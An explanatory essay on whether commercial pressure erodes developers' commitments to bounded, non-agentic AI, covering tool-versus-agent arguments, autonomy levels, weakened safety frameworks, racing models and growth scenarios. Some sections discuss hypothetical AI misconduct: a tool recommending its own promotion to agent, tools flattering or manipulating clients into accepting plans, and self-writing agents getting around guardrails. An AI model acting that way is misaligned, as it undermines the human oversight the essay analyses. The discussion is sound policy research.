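# Whether commercial incentives erode commitments to bounded, non-agentic AI

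## What a commitment to bounded AI promises, and how to tell when it has eroded

Bounded AI is artificial intelligence that its developer has deliberately limited in the domains it covers, the actions it may take or the time it may run unsupervised. Some developers have publicly committed to such limits. Microsoft pledged in 2025 to build a "humanist superintelligence" that stays under human control, and LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the same year, works on AI that does not act in the world. Much of the industry is moving the other way, toward agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal, using software or other tools, without a person directing each step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent general-purpose agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. Developers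 had launched 24 of them, or given them major new agentic features, within the previous two years.

If developers keep their promises to limit AI even when the market rewards breaking them, people may get much of the benefit of advanced AI without handing over control. Governments and customers who rely on these promises have little protection if commercial pressure (the pull on a developer from revenue, investors, customers and rivals) wears them down. Developers also loosen limits for good reasons, and the two cases can look alike from outside.

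### Tools and agents

Much of the vocabulary comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why it would not recommend the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He objected that the institute treated every powerful AI as something that would act on the world in pursuit of a goal. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

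In Karnofsky's account, tool AI and agent AI both start by computing, from a set of data, which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then executes that action, while the tool reports it to a person in a usable form, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring options, and leaves the action to them.

A developer can therefore keep a promise to build only tools and still build powerful systems, since a tool's computation may be as powerful as an agent's. Karnofsky found this hopeful, because wherever programmers can separate the computation from the instruction to execute its result, they can leave that instruction out. But a developer with an excellent tool can just as easily add the instruction and turn the tool into an agent, and the writer Gwern Branwen later replied to Karnofsky that competition would push developers to do so. Karnofsky had already considered a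 similar worry, that teams would build agents to outrace each other, and answered that it called for security measures against reckless launches.

Karnofsky's 2012 essay also allowed some legitimate loosening. He suggested that people might let a tool skip particular steps of human review when it collects data, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

### Four limits under one word

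"Bounded" covers at least four separate restrictions. The first limits the breadth of a system's domain. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) calls this breadth generality and grades it from specialised systems to general-purpose ones. The second limits the actions a system may take, such as whether it can only read a database or can also write to it, send email and spend money. The third requires the system to stop at certain points until a person approves its next action. The fourth limits whether the system may start work or keep running unprompted. At the lowest level of permitted autonomy in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), agents carry out bounded tasks only when a person calls them.

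A system can be tightly limited on one of these and loosely limited on another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, processing large volumes of sums unsupervised. The opposite case is an agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for direction. HubSpot's Breeze agents, a commercial product that businesses configure for their own workflows, also combine tight and loose limits. According to Staufer and colleagues, the agents act mostly within a company's internal databases and tools and need approval by default, but one that starts automatically when data change can run without approval.

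Human approval is also a limited safeguard, because whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and not on who authorised it (*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, 2026). For example, a person's approval doesn't make an irreversible payment reversible.

A commitment to "bounded" AI means little until the developer specifies which kind of limit it intends. A system limited to medicine might still work for days without supervision, and its developer could truthfully call it bounded.

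### Levels of autonomy

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person's instruction or approval. Feng and colleagues grade it by the user's role, which moves from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer as autonomy increases. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Better models make removing an approval step more attractive, and perhaps safer, but removing it is still a choice, and a developer cannot justify that choice simply by saying that its models have improved.

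In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues instead define the levels by what the AI model controls inside a program. All four work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models.

| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow | The whole flow |
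| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody build the last kind, which they define as systems able to write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". At the four lower levels, developers control the code a system can reach, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. A system that writes its own code may get around its guardrails or open breaches its developers did not foresee. Errors also compound when each step builds on the last, and an outsider who hijacks an agent gains whatever access the agent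 had. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 American warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and that the mistake was caught only because people checked one system against another. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy to offset these harms, and prefer semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

The paper also notes that some researchers hold that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would be fully autonomous by nature, and that its advocates expect it to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even then. Their case rests on earlier research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, without measured accident rates at each level of autonomy. It gives good reason to expect risk to rise as people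 cede control, but it doesn't establish how much safety a given approval step adds. A developer would need that figure to show that the step had become unnecessary.

### Who can change a commitment, and at what cost

A commitment is a developer's public statement that it will keep a limit. An essay is the easiest kind to abandon, because the developer can publish another or let the old one lapse, and doing so damages only its reputation. The developer can also edit its usage policy, the rules it imposes on its customers.

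The record is mixed even for pledges to a government, which look firmer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%. On the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores partly measure disclosure, since a company that kept its commitments without saying so would also score badly, but outsiders would find it hard to tell that company from one that broke them.

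Developers of the most capable models write their own safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and handle catastrophic risks, and they can rewrite them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The best scored 34% and the median was 18%. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Such wording lets a developer relax its practice without changing the text.

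California has given these documents some legal force through SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, AGORA's copy), which applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must comply with their own published frameworks and must publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. Each breach carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can pursue it. An earlier version had a $10 million maximum and required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists both among the provisions that legislators cut to meet opponents' concerns. At least under these provisions, a developer can avoid a fine for breaking its framework by first weakening the framework and explaining why. And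 because the frameworks concern catastrophic risk, the law does not back a general promise to build bounded AI unless the developer includes that promise in its framework.

A charter is harder to change, especially when someone outside the company oversees it. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) under which its certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. OpenAI must also give Delaware's Attorney General advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a safety committee of the controlling nonprofit's board can stop a product release, but quoted a critic who called the nonprofit's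 control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. These provisions govern who makes decisions and on what grounds, but they don't set any particular limit on autonomy.

A developer needs the other party's consent to change a contract, but this protects a limit only if the other party wants to keep it. A customer who is paying for more autonomy will readily agree to loosen the limit.

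### Four signs that a limit has loosened

The clearest sign that a commitment has eroded is a change in its wording. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive safety frameworks and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For instance, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. The later version dropped the figure, while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened".

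Companies' own summaries are a poor guide to such edits. Where a developer had published a summary of its revision, someone who read only that summary could not have identified 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a mention of the general class of commitment is enough. On the stricter count, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings went unidentified. Anyone checking a limit therefore has to compare the versions directly. Zhu does not infer a motive from these findings. One weakness of the coding is that language models carried out the reliability checks and no second person coded the changes independently.

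A developer can also keep the wording of its commitment while changing what a term such as "full autonomy" means. Mitchell and colleagues' table puts any model that writes and runs new code at the top level, which would include ordinary coding agents, but their written definition covers only code that goes beyond set constraints. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues place browser agents, which operate websites for their users, in the top two of Feng's five levels. A company that had promised never to build fully autonomous AI could sell a browser agent and choose a definition under which it had kept its promise.

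Sometimes a company's products stop following a commitment even though its wording hasn't changed. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, so the evidence has to come from default settings, release notes and product tests. Someone reading HubSpot's manual would find the default approval setting satisfactory, but might never learn how many customers run agents that skip approval.

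Finally, a developer can pass responsibility for limits to its customers. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms on which businesses build their own agents, among them Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protections. Platforms for businesses also tend to leave it to the customer to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The limits are still available, but the customer decides whether to apply them, and may face the same commercial pressure as the developer while knowing less about how the model behaves.

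### Three explanations for the same change

A relaxation is any loosening of a limit, whatever the reason or result. Erosion is a relaxation that is best explained by commercial pressure and is not matched by an equally protective safeguard or by evidence that the limit was unnecessary. A developer might instead relax a limit because it learned that the limit served no useful purpose, as Karnofsky imagined with review steps, or because a government or other outside body demanded the change. For example, a defence ministry might want fewer restrictions on use, or a company might respond to a new statute by moving commitments into a separate compliance document, which a reader of the original framework would see as a removal.

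Timing helps show why a company relaxed a limit. A relaxation that comes weeks after a competitor's launch, with no new safety finding in between, points to commercial pressure. This is weak evidence by itself, because a single technical advance can lead several companies to loosen the same limit at once. The evidence is stronger if the company's own rules tie its limits to what its rivals do. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall collectively.

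If a limit had become unnecessary, the developer should be able to point to safety evidence, published before the change, that covers the tasks and level of autonomy the change allows. Tests published afterwards may be sound, but they cannot show why the developer made the change. Companies have a strong incentive to cite evidence rather than revenue, so an admission of competitive pressure deserves more weight than a denial.

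Whether a change counts as erosion depends as much on what replaces the old safeguard as on the developer's motive. Suppose a developer stops requiring approval before each file edit but confines the agent to a copy of the files, so that a person can discard the result. For file edits, this may protect the user as well as approval did, but it would not undo a sent email or a bank transfer. Where the replacement works, the change is a relaxation rather than erosion, even if the developer made it to win customers.

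Limits that held need the same scrutiny, because a developer that keeps a restriction that no customer wanted loosened has shown little about whether promises survive in a market. Better evidence comes from cases where loosening the restriction would have been profitable and the developer, or someone with power over it, refused.

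## The theory that markets favour agents, and the replies

A limit on AI comes under commercial pressure only if someone can earn more without it. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect that. Agents are worth more to their users because they do not wait for a person to act. They also become more capable, because a system that can choose its own actions can learn and reason more efficiently. A developer that sticks to tools loses speed if only the first reason holds, but if the second holds too, its systems will also be less intelligent than its rivals' and its commitment to tools will be much harder to keep.

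### The slow human step

The first argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As some parts of a process get faster, the slowest remaining part takes up more of the total time and limits any further gain. Gwern applies the law to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, a better program cannot make the whole process more than twice as fast.

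The pressure grows when, for example, AI takes over the nine hours of work in a ten-hour office job but a person still spends the other hour reviewing it.

| Speed of the work | Time with review | Time without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pace | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.1 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 2.1 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 0.09 hours | About 12 times faster |

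The review still takes an hour, so the job can never take less than that. Review used to be a tenth of the job and is now almost all of it. Gwern concludes that a firm may eventually prefer an unsupervised agent that is worse in many other ways, if it is much faster or cheaper.

These figures measure how long one job takes, which matters much more in trading than for a tax return due next month. The pressure to drop human review looks weaker when measured by cost. If a person's time costs $50 an hour, the job originally cost $500. With AI doing the work and a person reviewing it, the job costs $50 plus computing. A firm that keeps the review has already saved most of the labour, and dropping it would save another $50 however fast the AI becomes. But if computing costs $5 a job, rivals without review can charge little more than $5, while a firm that keeps it must charge at least $55. The pressure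 then depends on whether customers will pay the difference.

Gwern adds that people want results more than advice, just as a driver would rather be at the destination than get good directions to it. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of advanced AI, likewise argues that the industry is moving to agents because they are what users want and what excites investors. Its evidence is mostly company announcements, such as a January 2025 post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Such announcements show what companies hoped to sell, but not how much autonomy customers would accept.

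Human review can also reduce accuracy. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. According to Gwern, the human players at first chose most of the moves and later picked among moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. Once reviewers introduce more errors than they catch, even a cautious customer should want to remove them, and doing so would not count as erosion. Chess players could see that the human had become a liability because chess has fixed rules and every game has a clear result, but few businesses get such clear evidence.

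### When a check pays for itself

Firms weigh the speed they gain by skipping review against the losses that review prevents. A check pays for itself when its cost is less than the error rate times the share of errors it catches times the cost of an error to the firm.

If a check costs $50 and catches 80% of errors, and one job in 100 contains an error, each check prevents 0.008 errors on average. The firm therefore gains by checking only when an error costs it more than $6,250. If a better model makes an error in one job in 1,000, the threshold rises to $62,500. If the firm also bears only a tenth of the harm, while its customers or strangers bear the rest, an error must cause more than $625,000 of total harm before the firm gains by checking.

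Greater reliability and unpriced harm both give a firm less reason to pay for review. If errors have become rare and the firm would pay for all of them, it is reasonable to drop a check that costs more than it saves. But unpriced harm can lead a firm to drop a check that is worth doing. Suppose an error does $200,000 of damage and occurs once in 1,000 jobs, so the expected damage is $200 per job. A $50 check that prevents $160 of that damage is worth its price, but a firm that bears a tenth of the damage saves only $16 by checking and has a reason to stop.

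People may also catch a smaller share of errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve step after step stop paying close attention. They also review evidence that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to supervise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system more than it deserves. If these effects halve the catch rate to 40%, every threshold above doubles. A firm could then truthfully say that its review achieves little, even though a better-designed review might have been worth keeping. Mitchell and colleagues recommend building pauses into the interface and rotating reviewers.

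Review can remain just as worthwhile when a system becomes more reliable, because firms may respond by giving the system more important work. If errors become ten times rarer but each one costs ten times as much, review is worth as much as before. Courts and legislators can give firms more reason to review by making them pay for more of the harm they cause.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the gap between what AI can do cheaply and what people can afford to check. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is the expert's wage multiplied by the time an error takes to appear, divided by the expert's experience. That time may be milliseconds for a faulty line of code and years for an investment. Firms automate a task when a machine costs less than a person, but verification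 is affordable only when it costs less than the task's budget for checking. Tasks that meet only the first condition are candidates for unverified automation.

Catalini and colleagues expect this group of tasks to grow, partly because automation removes the junior jobs in which future experts learn. But part of this result follows from their definitions. When a machine can carry out a check, as with a software test, they count that check as ordinary work, not human verification. The remaining checks are therefore, by definition, those that only scarce experts can do. The model explains why firms might deploy unchecked systems, but it does not measure how many tasks are in the gap today.

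### Whether acting makes a system more capable

Gwern's second argument is that some data are more informative than others, so a system that chooses its own data can learn from less of it. Suppose a system must find the dose at which a chemical becomes toxic, on a scale from 0 to 100. If it tests doses at random, it needs on the order of 100 tests to find the answer to within one unit. If it chooses each dose to halve the remaining range, it needs seven. Statisticians have proved similar reductions for simple problems, and Gwern argues that the principle applies throughout AI. A system can choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on, how to design its successor and which experiments to run in the world.

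One of Gwern's examples is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. It surpassed people after it began playing against itself, which exposed it to positions that were not in those records. Gwern concedes that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, but expects their advantage to widen as hardware improves and tasks get harder.

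Most of these choices don't affect the outside world, which weakens the argument against tools. A network that decides which part of a photograph to study is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense if it only reports its answer. AlphaGo's self-play took place inside a computer. A developer could get much of the benefit during training and still sell a product that only gives advice. The argument is stronger where a system can learn only by trying things in the real world, as in much of robotics.

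Gwern replies that the boundary between a program and its surroundings is less firm than this. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, changes the traffic it measures because so many drivers follow its routes. Gwern also supposes that Google keeps testing variations to increase use of the service, in which case commerce has already turned the tool into something like an agent. In a more concrete case, YouTube switched its recommendation system from predicting which video a user would watch next to reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding good results. The new version took account of how each suggestion would affect what the user did later. The lead researcher called it "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years". Users still chose every video, so a system can gain influence over what people approve even when it still formally needs their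 approval.

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool does, because it can always report instead of acting. It therefore matches the tool when action is useless and does better when action helps. The mathematics is sound, since adding options cannot make the best available choice worse.

The proof assumes that the agent picks the best option. Gwern states part of this assumption by requiring enough data for the agent to learn when not to act and a long enough horizon for its experiments to be worthwhile. The assumption is hard to satisfy in practice. Suppose an agent gains $10 by acting on each of 99 jobs, then loses $2,000 through a mistaken action on the hundredth. It could have done nothing on that last job, but it finishes $1,010 behind a tool that never acts. The proof also assumes that the ability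 to act adds no risk or expense. An agent with access to a bank account creates a security risk even when it makes no payments, and its owner may have to pay for monitoring and insurance. A customer might reasonably pay more for a system that cannot act, even if the agent usually recognises when it should do nothing.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak questions how much acting contributes to capability. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compares a large language model to a forklift, which adds to the strength of whoever drives it and has no goals of its own. Developers train such a model mainly to predict the next piece of text in a fixed body of data. This lets them run trillions of training steps, which would be impossible if the system had to act and wait for a result each time. Barak estimated that prediction took 99.9% of the computing behind models like GPT-3.5, and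 said that a small amount of further training then turned the predictor into a chatbot or an agent.

Barak's point addresses the claim that a developer of tools must fall behind in intelligence, but not the economic argument. Barak says explicitly that he is not claiming tools alone would bring the same economic benefits as agents. The point may even make commitments to non-agentic AI look more fragile. If nearly all of an agent's capability comes from a predictor that a company already owns, the company can turn its tool into an agent cheaply. A commenter on the post replied that competition would push companies to do so. The 99.9% figure is also out of date. Developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, which strengthens Gwern's argument but does not show that the finished product must act unsupervised.

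### A tool that recommends its own promotion

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's own advice could lead people to give it more autonomy. Suppose someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. A good plan makes full use of those resources, including the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anything else available. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent pursuing that goal. The more capable the tool, the better this plan becomes. This step might not be explicit. The plan could be a complicated scheme that makes the tool an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people constantly consult the tool and always follow its advice.

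A commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that carried on. Another participant answered that a tool can suggest one plan and stop as instructed, yet the plan may be one that turns it into an agent. One commenter pointed out that many existing tools, such as compilers and contact management software, do not become agents. The argument does require a system that can consider itself as one of the means to an end, but the ordinary commercial version requires much less. A manager who asks a chatbot how to cut the cost of processing invoices may well be told that the software could process them directly, and that may be good advice.

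More worryingly, a tool might manipulate people into accepting its plan. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that developers can avoid this by changing how they score advice. For example, one plan might be worth $100 to a client who has a 50% chance of accepting it, while a flattering plan is worth $70 and has a 90% chance of acceptance. If developers reward the results of advice, the flattering plan scores higher, with an expected value of $63 against $50. If they instead reward a plan's value assuming the client accepts it, the $100 plan scores higher, and the tool gets no reward for being persuasive.

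This removes one motive for deception. An honest adviser would still recommend that it be given more authority whenever that was the best plan, and a client under commercial pressure would make the decision. Drexler also warns that companies competing for users may prefer appealing advice to helpful advice, as already happens with news.

### Services instead of a general agent

Drexler's larger reply is that buyers want services, such as translation, driving or spacecraft design, and no one service requires an agent that can do everything. An economy could meet new demands by using AI to develop new services, each with its own tests and limits. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services" and argues that it would leave little practical reason to build a general agent that modifies itself.

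Drexler argues that oversight need not slow this work down. He says people can delay a process by taking part in it, but can set its goals and monitor it from outside. In the invoice office, a person could check yesterday's invoices while the AI handles today's. If a review costs $50, checking one job in ten would cut the average cost to $5 per job and could still reveal a systematic fault. However, it would miss most isolated errors and would not recall a payment already sent. Drexler's claim about speed covers basic AI research and sets aside applications that act directly on the world, where commitments to bounded AI matter most.

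Drexler also separates decisions by how quickly people must make them. Missile defence and financial trading reward fast reactions, so competition there favours handing control to AI. Strategy allows more time, and a system that can make excellent strategic decisions can instead offer people excellent options. He therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority. Much commercial work lies between these cases. An executive may keep control of the company's direction while its software settles thousands of refunds a day without human approval.

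Drexler counts agents as services if their tasks are stable and bounded. His theory therefore supports limiting an AI system's domain, resources and running time more than it supports forbidding the system to act. So far the market is less neatly divided into bounded services than he envisaged, because companies sell many general-purpose agents. These are still far from the self-modifying general agent he thought unnecessary. He nevertheless expected someone to build that agent unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to.

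### Races between developers

A firm may drop precautions it would otherwise keep if it fears losing to a rival. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this as a contest between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning.

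The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

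If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, from the extra risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. More rivals and greater enmity therefore reduce caution, while a larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more to the outcome than skipping precautions.

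Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk of disaster. The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that differences in skill can be up to twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
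| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level is limited to its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Adding teams usually raises the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

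For a developer of bounded AI, the precaution might be an approval step that slows its product. The model shows how firms could each choose sensibly and still all end up less cautious than they would like. But a race does not always reduce safety. In the first cell of the table, which covers two rivals that know neither their own strength nor each other's, nobody cuts corners and there is no risk.

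It is doubtful how far these results apply to a product market, because the model assumes that caution slows a team down, allows only one winner and has no customers who might prefer a safer product. Armstrong and colleagues present it as a simple model and suggest refinements such as uncertain knowledge and enmity that varies between teams. Some later work moves in that direction. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay between when a company builds something internally and when its rivals can observe it, which is closer to the AI industry than assuming that rivals know everything or nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries deciding whether to accept a moratorium, conjectures that greater uncertainty about who is ahead would make restraint more stable. This agrees with the 2013 result, but the paper leaves the idea for future work.

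### Customers who pay for predictability

Racing models change considerably when careless developers can lose their customers. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams share the income from intermediate AI products in proportion to their speed, and a team that skips safety work may be found out and earn nothing in that round. Suppose there are two teams and skipping safety work doubles a team's speed. If only one team skips it, that team's share of the income rises from a half to two thirds. A chance of discovery above one in four wipes out that gain, ignoring the money saved on safety work and any prize for finishing first.

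Customers can also reward caution directly. Catalini and colleagues argue that as AI output becomes cheap, the ability to verify it and take responsibility for failures becomes a firm's most defensible advantage. They note that the first widely adopted AI products, such as chatbots and short pieces of code, produced results that users could check in seconds. A company might be able to charge more for an insured result than for an unchecked one, which would give it a reason to limit what its system may do. Drexler makes the related point that, in design work, asking people what they want is part of producing something they will buy.

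This reply depends on buyers being able to tell a careful supplier from a careless one before something goes wrong. If they cannot, the careful supplier bears the extra cost but cannot charge more. Contracts, audits and insurance can help, though they work best when failures are frequent enough to measure and easy to trace to the supplier.

Customers who want predictability do not always want human approval. A hospital might buy a scheduling system that can only move appointments, has passed extensive tests and comes with a guarantee. The system could run all night without consulting anyone and still be entirely predictable. The hospital would be paying for limits on the system's domain and actions, and might consider an approval step a nuisance.

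### How far the theory reaches

If the theory is right, firms should drop approval steps first in work that AI does much faster than people can check, especially where several rivals sell similar products and errors are rare or harm people outside the firm. Approval steps should last longer where a firm bears the losses from its own mistakes and an hour's delay matters little. Limits on an AI's domain should be easier to keep than approval steps, since a narrow agent can still be fast.

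The strength of the pressure depends on quantities that the theory does not specify, such as the error rate and the firm's share of the harm. In the review example, cutting both tenfold raised the threshold for checking from $6,250 to $625,000. Rough estimates of these quantities are therefore not enough to tell whether a given firm would profit by dropping its review.

The theory also cannot predict whether a particular firm will abandon its commitment to non-agentic AI. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". This claim fits any outcome, because a firm that keeps its commitment can be said to have resisted the pressure.

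## Growth models of what giving up autonomy would cost

The theory gives reasons to expect commercial pressure towards agents, but it does not estimate how much an economy limited to AI tools would forgo. Growth models, which project the output of a whole economy, offer one way to estimate this. The most direct attempt is *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND that compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people, while in "Agent World" it can do any job at least as well as a person and can copy itself.

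Sytsma chose these scenarios as extremes and expects the real economy to fall between them. Most promises of bounded AI also fall between them, because a developer that sells agents for one narrow domain, or agents that stop for approval, gives up less autonomy than it would in Tool World.

### How the two worlds work

In Tool World, output follows a standard equation:

Y = K^α × (A × L_H)^(1−α)

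Y is gross domestic product (GDP), K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, and L_H is the number of human workers. A is the level of technology, which multiplies what each worker can produce. The exponent α is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.35. At that value, doubling only the number of workers raises output by about 57%.

Agent World adds artificial workers to the human ones:

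Y = K^α × (A × (L_H + ω × L_AI))^(1−α)

L_AI is the number of AI agents at work, and ω is the number of people each one can replace, from 1 to 10. A value of 10 represents an agent that works around the clock at about twice a person's productivity.

The number of agents is L_AI = χ × K_c, where K_c is the stock of computing hardware and χ is the number of agents each unit can run. The economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on hardware, and the price of hardware falls by 15% a year. From some date between 2026 and 2030, χ also rises as hardware gets cheaper, which represents agents helping to create more agents. Higher output then pays for more hardware, which runs more agents, which raise output further.

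AI also affects technology, A, which grows as researchers find new ideas. Ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so steady progress requires more and more research. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. In Agent World, AIs work as researchers alongside humans, and each AI does the work of 1 to 20 people.

### An average that a few runs pull up

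Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain quantities afresh from their ranges each time.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy was 3.55 times as large as Tool World's by 2045, but that figure is a poor guide to a typical run. Twenty years of growth at the mean rates (5.8% for Agent World and 2.0% for Tool World) would make Agent World's economy only about 2.1 times as large. Growth at the median rates would make it about 1.65 times as large.

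The gap arises because a few runs with explosive growth dominate the average. If Agent World finished 1.65 times as large in nine runs out of ten and 20.6 times as large in the tenth, the average would be about 3.55, although no run ended near it. In some of Sytsma's runs, Agent World finished several orders of magnitude larger.

Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In these runs, hardware was scarce and agents were inefficient. The equations also give human researchers a boost from AI tools only in Tool World, so an Agent World with very few agents can grow slightly more slowly.

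The gap depended most on χ, the number of agents per unit of hardware, which is also one of the least certain parameters. Sytsma varied it from 0.00001 to 0.01, but also estimated that an agent with the computing power of a human brain would use about a quarter of a unit in a working day, which implies a χ of around 4. The range may therefore be far too low, or human-level agents may need much more computing power than a brain does. Until someone settles that question, the results are better read as scenarios than as a forecast.

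### Assumptions behind the gap

Sytsma acknowledges that Agent World's lead is unsurprising, since the model defines Tool World as an economy limited by its human population. The size of the lead is more informative, and it results partly from how little the tools do in the model. They enter the Tool World equation only by speeding up research, so a tool that helps an accountant finish sooner adds nothing directly to output. After two decades, AI tools leave GDP just 3% higher than it would be without AI.

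Sytsma cites evidence that AI tools make people 14% to 60% more productive in a range of tasks, but applies these gains only to researchers. If every worker became 14% more productive, output would rise by about 9% under the same equation. A 60% improvement would raise it by about 36%. People in Agent World could use these tools too, but they supply a smaller share of its labour, so the gap between the worlds would narrow.

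The weak Tool World resembles a well-known low estimate of AI's effects. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. For example, if AI cut costs by 20% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by about 1%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports Acemoglu's result as a rise in GDP of 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. But the paper first circulated in May 2024, before OpenAI released its first agent, and it relies on existing estimates of which tasks AI can help with. It doesn't model a growing population of artificial workers, so it is weak evidence about how much agents would add.

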